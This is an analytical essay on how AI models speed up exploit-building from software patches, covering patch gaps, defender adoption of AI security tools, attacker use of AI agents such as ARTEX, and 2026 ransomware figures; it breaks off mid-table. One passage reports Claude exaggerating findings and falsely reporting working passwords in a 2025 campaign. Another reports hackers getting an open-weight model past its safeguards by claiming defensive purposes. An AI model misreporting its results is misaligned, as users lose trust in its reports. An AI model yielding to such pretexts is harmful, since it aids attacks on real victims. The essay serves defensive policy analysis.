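In June 2026, Anthropic published a study that tested whether AI models could build exploits from software patches. Claude Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that the researchers used only bugs disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Mythos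 Preview needed 31 minutes for its first demonstration of a Windows flaw and about 5.7 hours for its slowest exploit.

Public models did fairly well too. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 with 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each, according to SecurityWeek. Crashing a machine is much easier than taking control of it, but Anthropic found that its public models could also build some full exploits after it switched off their safeguards.

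Companies that manage their Windows machines centrally typically take seven days to get a patch to 90 percent of them, and force a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic's caution that a real campaign would still take further work. The exploits also require the attacker to already have some access to the machine, and more than half of the patches in each set did not lead to a working exploit. But one working exploit may be enough to attack a company that is late with all of its patches.

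### Hours to attack, weeks to install

Real attackers have been about as fast as the models in these experiments. Hido Cohen, who leads cyber research at the security firm Dream, described an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aimed it at government customers. Digital Today reports attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, and on another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. It also cites a Google report, *M-Trends 2026*, on cases where attacks came before organizations had deployed a patch.

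Companies are far slower. Their median time to patch critical bugs rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon's annual data breach report, cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Both figures predate the wave of disclosures in October 2026, which gave companies many more patches to install.

Comparing nine hours with 43 days exaggerates the danger, because nine hours comes from one unusually fast attack and 43 days is a typical repair time. Attackers also ignore most patched flaws. But if exploits become easier to produce, attackers could use more of these flaws, and f, the share of the flaws defenders find that users patch in time, could fall below the illustrative model's minimum of 0.5.

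Suppose attackers exploit one patched flaw in ten on the first day, when 2 percent of machines have the patch, and ignore the other nine. Then f is about 0.90. If AI makes exploits so easy to develop that attackers exploit six flaws in ten, f falls to about 0.41, even though companies install patches as fast as before. The share of patched flaws that attackers exploit may therefore matter more than the speed of the fastest attack.

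Government deadlines for fixing a vulnerability usually start only after attackers have begun exploiting it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date. On November 30 it added two flaws, giving agencies three days to fix one in a small file-sharing program called Rejetto HTTP File Server (HFS) and two weeks to fix the other.

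### A flaw that attackers left alone for months

A researcher at the security company Horizon3.ai found the Rejetto flaw with Mythos. An attacker could use the flaw to pose as the server's administrator and then run programs on the machine. The developers released a fix in July 2026, and the public record of the vulnerability dates from July 13, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026). Horizon3.ai published details on September 30. VulnCheck, which runs decoy servers to catch attackers, saw the first attempts to exploit it on October 1.

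VulnCheck's first-hand description of this activity was small-scale reconnaissance from a single Chinese internet address, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026). The attempts came one day after the detailed write-up but 80 days after the public record. Another researcher had published a working demonstration in late September, so it isn't clear which publication the attacker used.

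This timing makes patches look less dangerous than the Firefox experiment does. For about eleven weeks, attackers could have compared the old and new versions of the program, but VulnCheck reported no attempts to exploit the flaw. Attackers may have overlooked such a small program, or used the flaw where nobody was watching. Either way, publishing the details probably did more to trigger the later attempts than publishing the patch did. If attackers start to run cheap models on every new patch, including those for small programs, delaying the details will protect users less.

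Eleven weeks was also enough time for owners to update, but some still hadn't. In late November, the security company GreyNoise linked the flaw to a group it calls GT13. The group had taken over an HFS server and used it to relay attacks on servers that manage Check Point firewalls, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Two Days to Fix the HFS Bug Behind GT13* (2026). The owner of the HFS server had therefore exposed other organizations too.

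### An update without the fix

The developers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, store and build their code on their own copy of a program called GitLab. On October 12, GitLab released a fix for a flaw with the highest possible severity score. The next day, Alpine's team mistakenly updated to version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5, which contained the fix, according to Alpine Linux's *GitLab security incident* (2026).

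A week later, an attacker registered an account and began to probe the server. The attack crashed GitLab processes eight times, and four of those times the attacker got partway through the exploit. On October 22 the team updated again, to 19.3.6, but the server was still vulnerable. The flaw was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses. GitLab had fixed it only in the copy of Ruby included in its official packages, and Alpine's server used the standard version.

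The Ruby developers released their own fix on October 23. On October 26, Alpine's team discovered that its server still lacked the fix. The team closed the server to the public the next day, rebuilt it and reset every password. It found no evidence that the attacker had run any code, but couldn't rule it out, because a successful exploit would not have caused a crash and some of the logs were gone.

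A survey that checked only GitLab's version number would have wrongly counted this server as patched for four days. Installation figures can therefore overstate protection, especially for software that includes third-party code. There is no evidence from the incident that AI played any part, and the attacker didn't need a faster exploit, because they had a week after the fix came out. The team had tried to install the fix on the second day.

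### Did publishing patches cause attacks before AI?

Economists studied this question in the 2000s, when attackers had to read patches themselves. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on vulnerabilities that were secret, published without a patch, or published with a patch. Those published with a patch attracted the most attacks on average. Attacks spiked and later declined after a patch was released for a previously unknown flaw, but patches for flaws that were already public reduced attacks.

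That difference fits the idea that attackers learn about flaws from patches. A patch for a flaw that is already public gives them little new information and mostly protects users. But attackers may also prefer important flaws, which vendors patch first, so the higher average for patched flaws is weaker evidence than the spike.

The way a flaw is disclosed also affects attacks. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied flaws reported through programs that pay finders and privately inform vendors. These flaws were attacked less often, and the attacks spread less widely. In their later comparison of full and limited disclosure, Mitra and Ransbotham found that the type of disclosure affected the speed and spread of attacks but not their volume. Speed probably matters most to a company that needs 43 days to install a patch.

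### Weekly releases

Firefox and Chrome both release updates every week now. A simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment and goes into the next scheduled release. On average, an attacker then has a working exploit for this long before users can get the update:

| Time between releases | Exploit takes 12 hours | Exploit takes 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 13.5 days | 12.1 days |
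| One week | 3.0 days | 1.8 days |
| One day | 3 hours | none |

Releasing weekly instead of monthly removes more than three-quarters of this exposure. The benefit is smaller if fixes stay in a test version for several release cycles, so Ament and colleagues also recommend moving them from testing to release more quickly. They warn that even weekly releases might not be fast enough.

More frequent releases leave less time to catch mistakes. They also create work for maintainers who support several old versions and for companies that check every update by hand. Firefox's and Chrome's release schedules don't help devices that get updates on slower schedules. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI's researchers worry most about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months.

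### Hiding the fix until release

Projects could also keep a security fix out of their public code until the new version is ready. If they did this perfectly, attackers would learn nothing during the release delay. Mozilla uses a weaker form of this idea by describing fixes as ordinary improvements, but GLM 5.3 still identified the security fixes. Attackers can move quickly once a fix is visible. In August, according to KIberblick, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml proposed a security fix, and someone scanned it within ten minutes.

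When an open-source project keeps a fix secret, outsiders can't review or test it. Secrecy also works badly when many products share the same code. GitLab released its fix for the Ruby flaw 11 days before the Ruby developers released theirs. During that time, attackers could study GitLab's patch, while anyone who used standard Ruby in a program with the same weakness had no official Ruby release to install. Keeping a fix private helps these users only if everyone who ships the shared code releases it together, and each additional party makes a leak more likely.

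The curl project handles minor flaws in public, which seems reasonable when attackers would hardly bother to use them. For serious flaws, a few days of secrecy before the patch is released are probably worth the trouble, but after the release the flaw is no longer secret, even in closed software.

A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* lists further proposals for open-source projects. One is "virtual patching", in which a network service in front of the software blocks known attacks. This could protect a server before its owner installs the real fix, but it wouldn't help a person whose browser opens a malicious page, and attackers can sometimes disguise an attack so the service misses it.

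### Automatic updates

Automatic updates shorten the installation delay, which for most companies is the longest part of the patch gap. Companies often have good reason to hold updates back, since IT teams need to make sure patches won't crash important systems, and many patches require downtime, as Axios notes in its report on Anthropic's study.

Suppose an untested update has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage that costs a firm $200,000, and the firm can avoid that risk by waiting a week to see whether others have trouble. Waiting saves it $2,000 on average. If a break-in would cost the firm $1 million, installing the update at once makes sense if the chance of a break-in that week is above 0.2 percent. AI raises that chance by making exploits easier to produce, so waiting a week may no longer make sense even for firms that were right to do so in 2024.

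The firm will still tend to wait too long, because it has no financial reason to count other people's losses unless they can make it pay for them. If a break-in would also cost its customers and others $1 million, installing the patch immediately is better overall once the chance of a break-in is above 0.1 percent.

Automatic updates also make the source of updates a more valuable target. If the attacker on Alpine's server had altered the system's packages, users could have installed malicious code by updating promptly. Alpine's team compared the code with a developer's own copy and with records on all 45 build machines, and found no sign of tampering. The keys that prove a package is genuine had never been on the GitLab server. Other projects would need similar precautions before users could safely install every update immediately.

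### Patches written by AI

AI can shorten the repair delay by writing patches as well as finding flaws. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn argues that frontier models can now find and fix flaws faster than people, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes. The evidence on installation mostly supports this argument, though curl's experience suggests that writing a good patch still often takes a person.

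When vendors release patches faster, the patch gap also starts sooner and more often. If a technician can test and install ten updates a month and vendors begin to issue 30, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and attackers can study every patch in it. Vendors can reduce this problem by combining many fixes into one update, as browser makers do. But then one bad fix can hold up all the others, and AI-written fixes are not yet reliable enough to rule that out. In the hacking contest, more than half of the AI agents that patched something while defending machines failed to keep every service running. Each update that breaks something gives administrators another reason to delay the next one.

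## Who takes up the tools first, attackers or defenders?

A company that takes six weeks to install a critical patch will probably also be slow to start using AI for security. Anyone can open an account with a public model in a few minutes, but a company is only safer once somebody runs the model on its systems, understands the results and acts on them. The uptake lag is the time between a tool becoming available and a given group using it effectively. If attackers have the shorter lag, broad access can do harm at first, even if the model would help defenders more than attackers once everyone used it.

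### How many defenders use AI for security?

The most useful figures come from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that publishes official business statistics. Nordqvist (2026), in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, gives these shares for 2025:

| Enterprises | Share using AI for computer security |
|---|---|
| All | 5.3% |
| Large | 26.7% |
| Medium-sized | 9.6% |
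| Small | 3.7% |
| Information and communication | 18.1% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 8.9% |
| Accommodation and food services | 2.1% |

About 4.3 percent of all enterprises used AI for security in 2024. If that share kept growing at the same rate, it would reach half in about 11 years. Growth may well have been faster in 2026, as models became much more capable. The figures may also miss firms that don't know their antivirus software or email service uses AI.

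Access does not seem to be the main obstacle. Roughly a fifth of all businesses appear to have used AI, and only about a quarter of those used it for security. Firm size also matters more for security uses than for AI use in general. Large firms are more than twice as likely as the average firm to use AI at all, but about five times as likely to use it for security (Gibson, 2026, *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*).

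Other surveys give much higher numbers. Mallett (2026), in *83% of Organizations Are Using AI to Combat Rise of Cyberattacks*, reports a share three times even the OECD's figure for large firms. A survey of organizations with their own security teams would find more use than one that includes businesses such as restaurants. Differences in what counts as "use" probably explain some of the gap too, since the word can cover anything from asking a chatbot about a suspicious email to having an agent watch the whole network. O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Adoption Continues to Rise, But 70% Say They Need More Training*, puts AI use among small US businesses at 66 percent, up from 55 percent a year earlier, but "use" is just as ambiguous there, and most of it could be writing advertisements.

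The OECD's figures cover businesses, so they leave out local governments and volunteer open-source projects. Town halls and hospitals with old equipment and few technicians probably resemble small firms more than software companies. In open-source projects such as curl, outsiders often run the tools and send the maintainers what they find.

### Firms that used to be too much trouble to attack

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the slowest defenders "trailing-edge organizations". These firms depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. The small minority of leading-edge organizations, such as the biggest technology companies, take the risk of attack seriously and can change their systems in time to meet it. A UK government survey found that only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing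 security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor login, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

A trailing-edge organization can be large. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax received a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software component used in its websites. Its staff patched most of their systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate list of the company's equipment, but Equifax had not followed the advice. Equifax knew about the flaw but needed to find out where it was still running the old software. An AI agent might have done this if somebody had set it to work, but a model that finds new flaws would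 not have helped.

Murphy and Stone think that many firms neglected security because they did not expect to be attacked, and that this was usually a reasonable guess. Gibson (2026) reports in *As business turns to AI for cybersecurity, individuals expand privacy protection* that 17.7 percent of enterprises in OECD countries had a security incident in 2023. The rest had none, or none that they noticed, and a year like that gives managers no reason to raise the security budget.

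These firms were safe partly because skilled attackers were scarce. Attackers may pass up a profitable attack on a small firm if they have better targets. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimates that a human crew needs about two weeks for a ransomware intrusion. In one recent case, an attacker with a set of AI agents needed less than ten hours, according to Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026). At two weeks per attack, a crew can attack 26 firms a year and will choose those that look most profitable. At ten hours, agents running continuously could attack 876. The real number would be lower, because bargaining with victims and laundering the money still take people's time, but the hundredth most profitable target can no longer rely on attackers lacking the time to reach it.

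AI could expose trailing-edge firms in other ways too. It can help people with little technical training attempt attacks, and it can search public records to find vulnerable machines sooner. Attackers may also be harder to identify, because investigators rely on human habits such as reusing code or working at certain hours. Another possible explanation for the small number of attacks is that criminals hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to coordinate when more people can attack, and that attackers misjudge the damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, said it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

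The additional targets will usually have less to steal, so attackers' income should grow more slowly than the number of attacks, but victims' losses might not. The WannaCry worm of 2017 brought in about $250,000 in ransom and caused more than $4 billion in losses. It spread through machines whose owners had not installed a patch released two months earlier.

### What slows defenders down

A tool that raises alarms is only useful if somebody can check them. Suppose a firm has 10,000 logins a week, one of them by an intruder, and its AI tool catches the intruder but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other logins. The firm gets about 50 false alarms and one real one, which take almost 13 hours to check at 15 minutes each. If its only technician has two hours a week to spare, the real alarm will probably go unchecked. According to O'Bannon, 70 percent of small businesses want more AI training,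 which suggests that many would also struggle to judge the alarms they did read.

Buying a tool takes time as well. Nordqvist advises firms to ask for evidence of how a product performs on their own network, since a demonstration may only show how many alerts it can generate. The firm has to decide what data the tool may see, what it may do without permission and who responds when it finds something at night. Overall security budgets are also almost flat, even though AI is now the main reason for new spending, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026). A new AI tool will therefore often have to replace something else.

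Weak liability also slows the adoption of AI defenses, just as it slows patching. A firm bears the whole cost if a defensive agent locks its sales staff out of their accounts for a day, but Murphy and Stone note that it rarely has to compensate customers whose data it loses.

Low uptake can be a reasonable choice, though. CISA recommends that small businesses require a second login step, limit who can reach important systems and keep backups that they can restore. A business without these protections would gain more from adding them than from an AI tool that sends it alerts. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, the company's practice attackers mostly get in because accounts have too much permanent access, a problem that existed long before AI. The worry is that many trailing-edge firms have neither the basic protections nor the AI tools.

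### What attackers do with AI

ARTEX is the best-documented example of attackers taking up an openly available tool. It is a team of AI agents for authorized practice attacks, whose code a Chinese security engineer published for free in 2026. Users can connect it to any AI model and have it run a whole attack, from surveying the target to copying out data, with little human help. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that by October, hackers had used it against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions.

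The largest known campaign began with ConnectWise, a company that sells software to IT contractors. Its Cloud Backup service had permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 accounts in order to copy their data. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group stole the backup service's credentials and used ARTEX to try them on over 2,250 tenants, making as many as 2,900 attempts a minute. (A tenant is one customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud.)

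Rojas (2026) points out in *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* that that number counts targets, not victims. Most of the attempts failed, but Storm-0940 gained lasting, privileged access at what Microsoft calls "many organizations", in some cases less than three hours after first targeting them.

Microsoft also recorded a separate password-guessing campaign by the group from October 10 to 14. It targeted 327 accounts at eight organizations, and none of its more than 151,000 attempts succeeded. Nearly 98 percent of the activity ended in an account lockout, a much older defense than AI. The attackers peaked at about 2,900 failures per minute, but at that rate their roughly 111,000 failures on the busiest day would have taken only 38 minutes.

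People still played an important part in the ConnectWise attack. The security company Huntress found that its own data fit "scripted tooling, steered by an operator" (*AI, Scripts, Operator*). Storm-0940 has been active since 2021 and seems to have used AI mainly to do familiar tasks faster.

Other groups did the same. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that had used the software by November 25 to speed up existing work, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. They include Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which Microsoft classes as North Korean, and Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which it classes as Chinese. Another, Storm-3358, is after money and began using ARTEX against financial firms in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). The uptake lag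 for these six groups was therefore less than a year.

On October 8, the developer announced that ARTEX would become closed source and get no more public updates. Attackers can still use the copies they already have, so the change mostly affects people who wanted an up-to-date version to test their own networks.

Criminals have also begun to automate ransomware extortion. The first documented case, JadePuffer, dates from July 2026. Microsoft has since seen similar intrusions, which consistently began with internet-facing services that had known vulnerabilities. According to an AI-written news digest, Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike has counted four operators running campaigns with AI agents, one of which reached at least 15 health organizations in Argentina.

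It is hard to estimate a rate of uptake from these cases, because criminals don't report which tools they use. Microsoft says in its 2026 *Digital Defense Report* that attackers are getting the advantages of AI first, as Coker reports. But a Microsoft employee, summarizing the same report, adds that the volume of AI-run attacks remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions (Microsoft (2026)). Both can be true, since a few capable groups can move faster than the average firm while most criminals lag behind. The report mainly covers the year to June 2026, so the low volume may already be out of date. Microsoft also sells AI-based defenses and recommends investing in them, so its claim that attackers are ahead should be treated with some caution.

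### Why many criminals are in no hurry

Hackers on Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help with attacks. In some cases, they only had to tell the model that they wanted to protect their company, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Criminals who once bought stolen access to commercial models, or prompts to get around their safeguards, can now run a model like this themselves.

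Forum posts show interest, but not necessarily effective use. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who described these discussions to Axios, also said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks were not very good. Baker thinks criminals want to use AI to expand their operations but are not yet skilled enough to do so as much as they would like. Even a well-organized group had this problem in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results, just as defenders have to check alarms. Models have improved a great deal since then.

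Criminals who already make money without AI may put off adopting it because they would lose income while they switch. Suppose a crew earns $30,000 a month with stolen passwords and would have to stop work for two months to build its own system of agents. It would give up $60,000, and if the agents then raised its income by half, it would need four months to recover the money. A ready-made tool that takes two days to set up would cost the crew only $2,000 in lost income, which it would recover in four days. A free package such as ARTEX can therefore shorten the uptake lag even if the underlying model is no better. Packages for defenders can do the same, but a crew can switch as soon as its members agree, while a hospital may first need a budget, a contract and a test.

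### Protection for people who adopt nothing

A comparison of adoption rates makes defenders look weaker than they are, because a survey would count a company as one adopter even if it protects millions of others, as some do. Microsoft screens 5.2 billion emails a day for malicious software and phishing, and blocks 4.7 million new malicious files (Microsoft (2026)). If a better model improves those filters, a dentist whose email they screen benefits the same day, even without ever having used AI. In another example, from Murphy and Stone, Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and got it patched before the faulty version came out.

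A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 firms of equal size each lose $1,000 a year to attacks that arrive by email and $1,000 to attacks on their own servers. Attackers then take up AI, which raises both losses by half. AI defenses cut the new losses by 60 percent wherever somebody uses them. Fifty firms buy such defenses for both their email and their servers. An email provider that serves 700 of the firms, including those fifty, also adopts them, and a second layer of defense adds nothing. Total losses are:

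| | Before AI | Only the 50 firms adopt defenses | The email provider also adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $1,000,000 | $1,455,000 | $870,000 |
| Own servers | $1,000,000 | $1,455,000 | $1,455,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $2,910,000 | $2,325,000 |

Only about 5 percent of the organizations have adopted AI defenses in either case, yet the email provider alone prevents almost two-thirds of the increase in losses. If email had accounted for four-fifths of the original losses instead of half, total losses would have fallen slightly from their original level, to $1,974,000, even though attackers adopted AI faster. The 300 firms with another email provider would still have lost 50 percent more than before.

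Uptake surveys would be more informative if they also counted, for each type of attack, the users each adopter protects. Microsoft's data on how intrusions begin look more like the even split in the table than the four-fifths case. Phishing accounted for 23 percent of incidents in 2026, up from 7 percent in 2025, and attacks on internet-facing applications for 24 percent, up from 15 percent. These are shares of incidents, though, and one break-in through a server may do far more damage than one through a phishing email.

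Central defense is weakest where a firm runs its own software. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that Apple's and Google's security spending helps their customers, but many of those customers also have programs and equipment that no outside provider looks after. One example is Equifax's forgotten web application, whose flaw no improvement to employees' email or browsers would have fixed.

Central services can also spread harm. ConnectWise's customers had given one backup service access to their data, and the service's stolen credentials allowed Storm-0940 to target thousands of those customers at once. A count of the users each provider protects should therefore come with a count of those a breach would expose.

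Much of this protection does not depend on broad access. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla could get strong models even if developers offered them only to selected defenders, so most of the harm they prevent would count on both sides of the net-effect formula and cancel out. Their defenses still reduce the harm attackers can do with a widely available model, but the extra protection from broad access has to come mainly from people and firms that would otherwise have no strong model.

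IT contractors may be the most important of these. A contractor who looks after forty dental practices is probably too small to get into a restricted program, but can use a public model to check the settings of all forty. The practices would be safer even if none of the dentists had heard of the model. A contractor's mistakes can also make its clients less safe. In *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026), Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes management software for such contractors, says they could once make some mistakes and get by on luck. He thinks the speed of AI-driven attacks has removed "any margin of error" for those who are weak on the fundamentals.

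## Have attacks and losses risen as capable models spread?

Several counts of cyberattacks reached record highs in 2026, but they are weak evidence about what broad access to AI contributed. The data are best for ransomware. Ransomware gangs encrypt or steal a victim's files and demand money, and many name victims on public "leak sites" to increase the pressure. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 names on these sites in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Two other companies also reported records. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), and Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

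Z.ai released GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI used against Firefox, in the middle of that quarter. Check Point's monthly totals were 964 in July, 1,042 in August and 824 in September, so the count fell by 21 percent in the first full month after the release. This doesn't show that the model did no harm, because gangs often name a victim weeks after breaking in, and new users need time to learn a tool.

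### What leak sites count

Leak sites mainly list victims who have not paid, so the number of names can rise even if the number of attacks does not. Among clients for whom GuidePoint negotiated, half paid a ransom in the third quarter of 2025, and just under 21 percent did a year later. If gangs attack 1,000 firms and list every firm that does not pay, they list 500 firms at the first payment rate and about 790 at the second, an increase of 58 percent.

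The true effect is probably smaller. GuidePoint had only 18 negotiations in the earlier quarter and 29 in the later one, and a change this large would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Some gangs also name victims before the deadline for payment.

The names are the gangs' own claims, and they don't correspond one-to-one with attacks. A group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from older cases. In October, a new group called n0n listed more than 40 ports and shipping companies at once. The group probably reached them all through one maritime software supplier (Cimpanu, 2026, *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*).

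Check Point also found 117 active ransomware brands, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. These figures are consistent with AI making it easier for less skilled criminals to start a gang, but criminals also move between brands for other reasons. LockBit, once among the largest groups, has shrunk since a police operation in 2024, and researchers think some of its partners moved to rivals.

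### Payments and insurance

Gangs may be earning less per attack. About six of GuidePoint's clients paid a ransom in the third quarter, down from nine a year earlier, even though GuidePoint handled 61 percent more cases. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but total payments fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million. These clients are too few to represent all victims, and ransom is only part of what an attack costs.

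Some kinds of extortion had also become less profitable before GLM 5.3 appeared. *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), by Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, describes how the gang Cl0p buys an exploit for widely used business software and steals data from as many of the software's users as possible. Coveware estimates that nearly 25 percent of victims paid in Cl0p's first such campaign, in 2021, but by February 2026 it considered the method much less effective. A fall in payments after August is therefore not good evidence that AI was helping defenders.

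Insurers' data avoid the leak-site problem because firms report incidents whether or not they pay the ransom. Beazley Security, part of the insurer Beazley, saw about 38 percent more ransomware incidents in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026). Attackers had exploited an internet-facing service in 28 percent of the cases where Beazley could tell how they got in, twice the share in the second quarter.

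If those cases are typical, attacks through exposed services account for almost two-thirds of the increase. For every 100 incidents in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third. Attacks through exposed services rose from 14 to about 39, and all others from 86 to about 99. This rise fits the idea that AI has made exploits easier to produce better than any other ransomware figure does. But it covers only one quarter, and a single serious flaw in a popular product could have the same effect. Beazley's total can also grow because the company gains customers.

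The increase was much smaller among industrial companies, at 11 percent, according to Mooney (2026), in *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026*.

Reported fraud losses are harder to connect to vulnerabilities, since most fraud works by deceiving people. Many victims never report it, and those who do may take months to notice. Some extortion also relies on deception. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners at law firms that gangs are phoning and emailing them to trick them into giving up data. A software patch would not stop this campaign, which Coveware expects to affect most of the 100 largest American law firms.

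### More vulnerabilities can be good news

The number of published vulnerabilities is also high. VulnCheck estimates that Anthropic's 442 CVE records make up about 0.5 percent of the year's total, which implies that 80,000 to 98,000 records had appeared by November. But each record describes a flaw that somebody found and reported, usually one that already existed. A large rise can mean that defenders are searching harder, programmers are writing worse code, or both.

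The timing also makes open-weight models an unlikely cause of the first jump. The increase in serious vulnerabilities at large organizations that Epoch AI measured came months before GLM 5.3, in April and May, when Anthropic was giving selected defenders free use of Mythos Preview.

CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities is closer to a measure of harm, but a flaw gets one entry no matter how many servers attackers use it against. The catalog also depends on somebody noticing an attack, so more decoy servers and better logs will add entries even if attackers do nothing new.

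### Black October

A run of serious disclosures and break-ins in October 2026 became known as "Black October". The most alarming disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that security teams at Calif and at Google's subsidiary Wiz had each found both flaws with the help of leading commercial AI models. Calif was working in an OpenAI program for defenders. An audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers had not fixed it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. This suggests that old reports of seemingly harmless flaws can become dangerous once a model can turn them into exploits.

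The developers planned to disclose the flaws on October 22, but two days earlier somebody revealed the plan on the programmers' forum Hacker News, without giving technical details. That evening PHP announced that it would release its fix a day early, on October 21, according to *PHP2Shell* (2026), from the similarly named news site The Hacker News. Silcock reports that the PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for a leaked video of the exploit, and blamed another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too soon.

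Many servers had no official fix to install, because PHP supports only its four newest branches. About 884,000 internet-facing servers, or 59 percent of those that reported a PHP version, reported an older one. Nobody had yet confirmed that all the older versions were vulnerable.

Attackers immediately tried to exploit the flaws, but there is little evidence that they succeeded. By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Japanese banks had nevertheless gone offline. Such outages cost money but don't appear in counts of break-ins.

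Some early reports of break-ins were also unreliable. On October 23, Unit 42 linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. Two days later, it withdrew the link because it could not confirm how the attackers got in, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks, but these were on decoy servers set up to be easy targets.

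CISA added the flaws to its catalog on October 26, five days after saying it had seen no exploitation. By October 29, the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Dream, another security company, described a more serious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese group. The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broke into 24. On 22 of these, it only installed a way to return later. It used the other two to attack a network affiliated with the US government.

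Dream found that the attacker behind this campaign had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used the Chinese services DeepSeek and Kimi. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted. It is less clear whether the attacker needed AI to build it. It is also less clear whether open weights mattered, since all three tools are available as public services.

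The danger from PHP continued after October. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that could again let attackers run code in some circumstances.

GitLab also released a fix on October 21 for a flaw with the highest possible severity score. The flaw affected every self-hosted version since 2014, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Administrators who had installed the previous fix nine days earlier had to update again, while users of GitLab's own website were already safe. GitLab had seen no attacks through the new flaw. The attacker who targeted Alpine Linux used the earlier flaw, and The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) adds that the attacker downloaded Alpine's version of GitLab, apparently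 to adapt the exploit to it.

### Which attacks involved AI?

Many people discussed these flaws together with break-ins that happened around the same time. The table separates them, using what investigators had reported by early December:

| Event | Known break-ins | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
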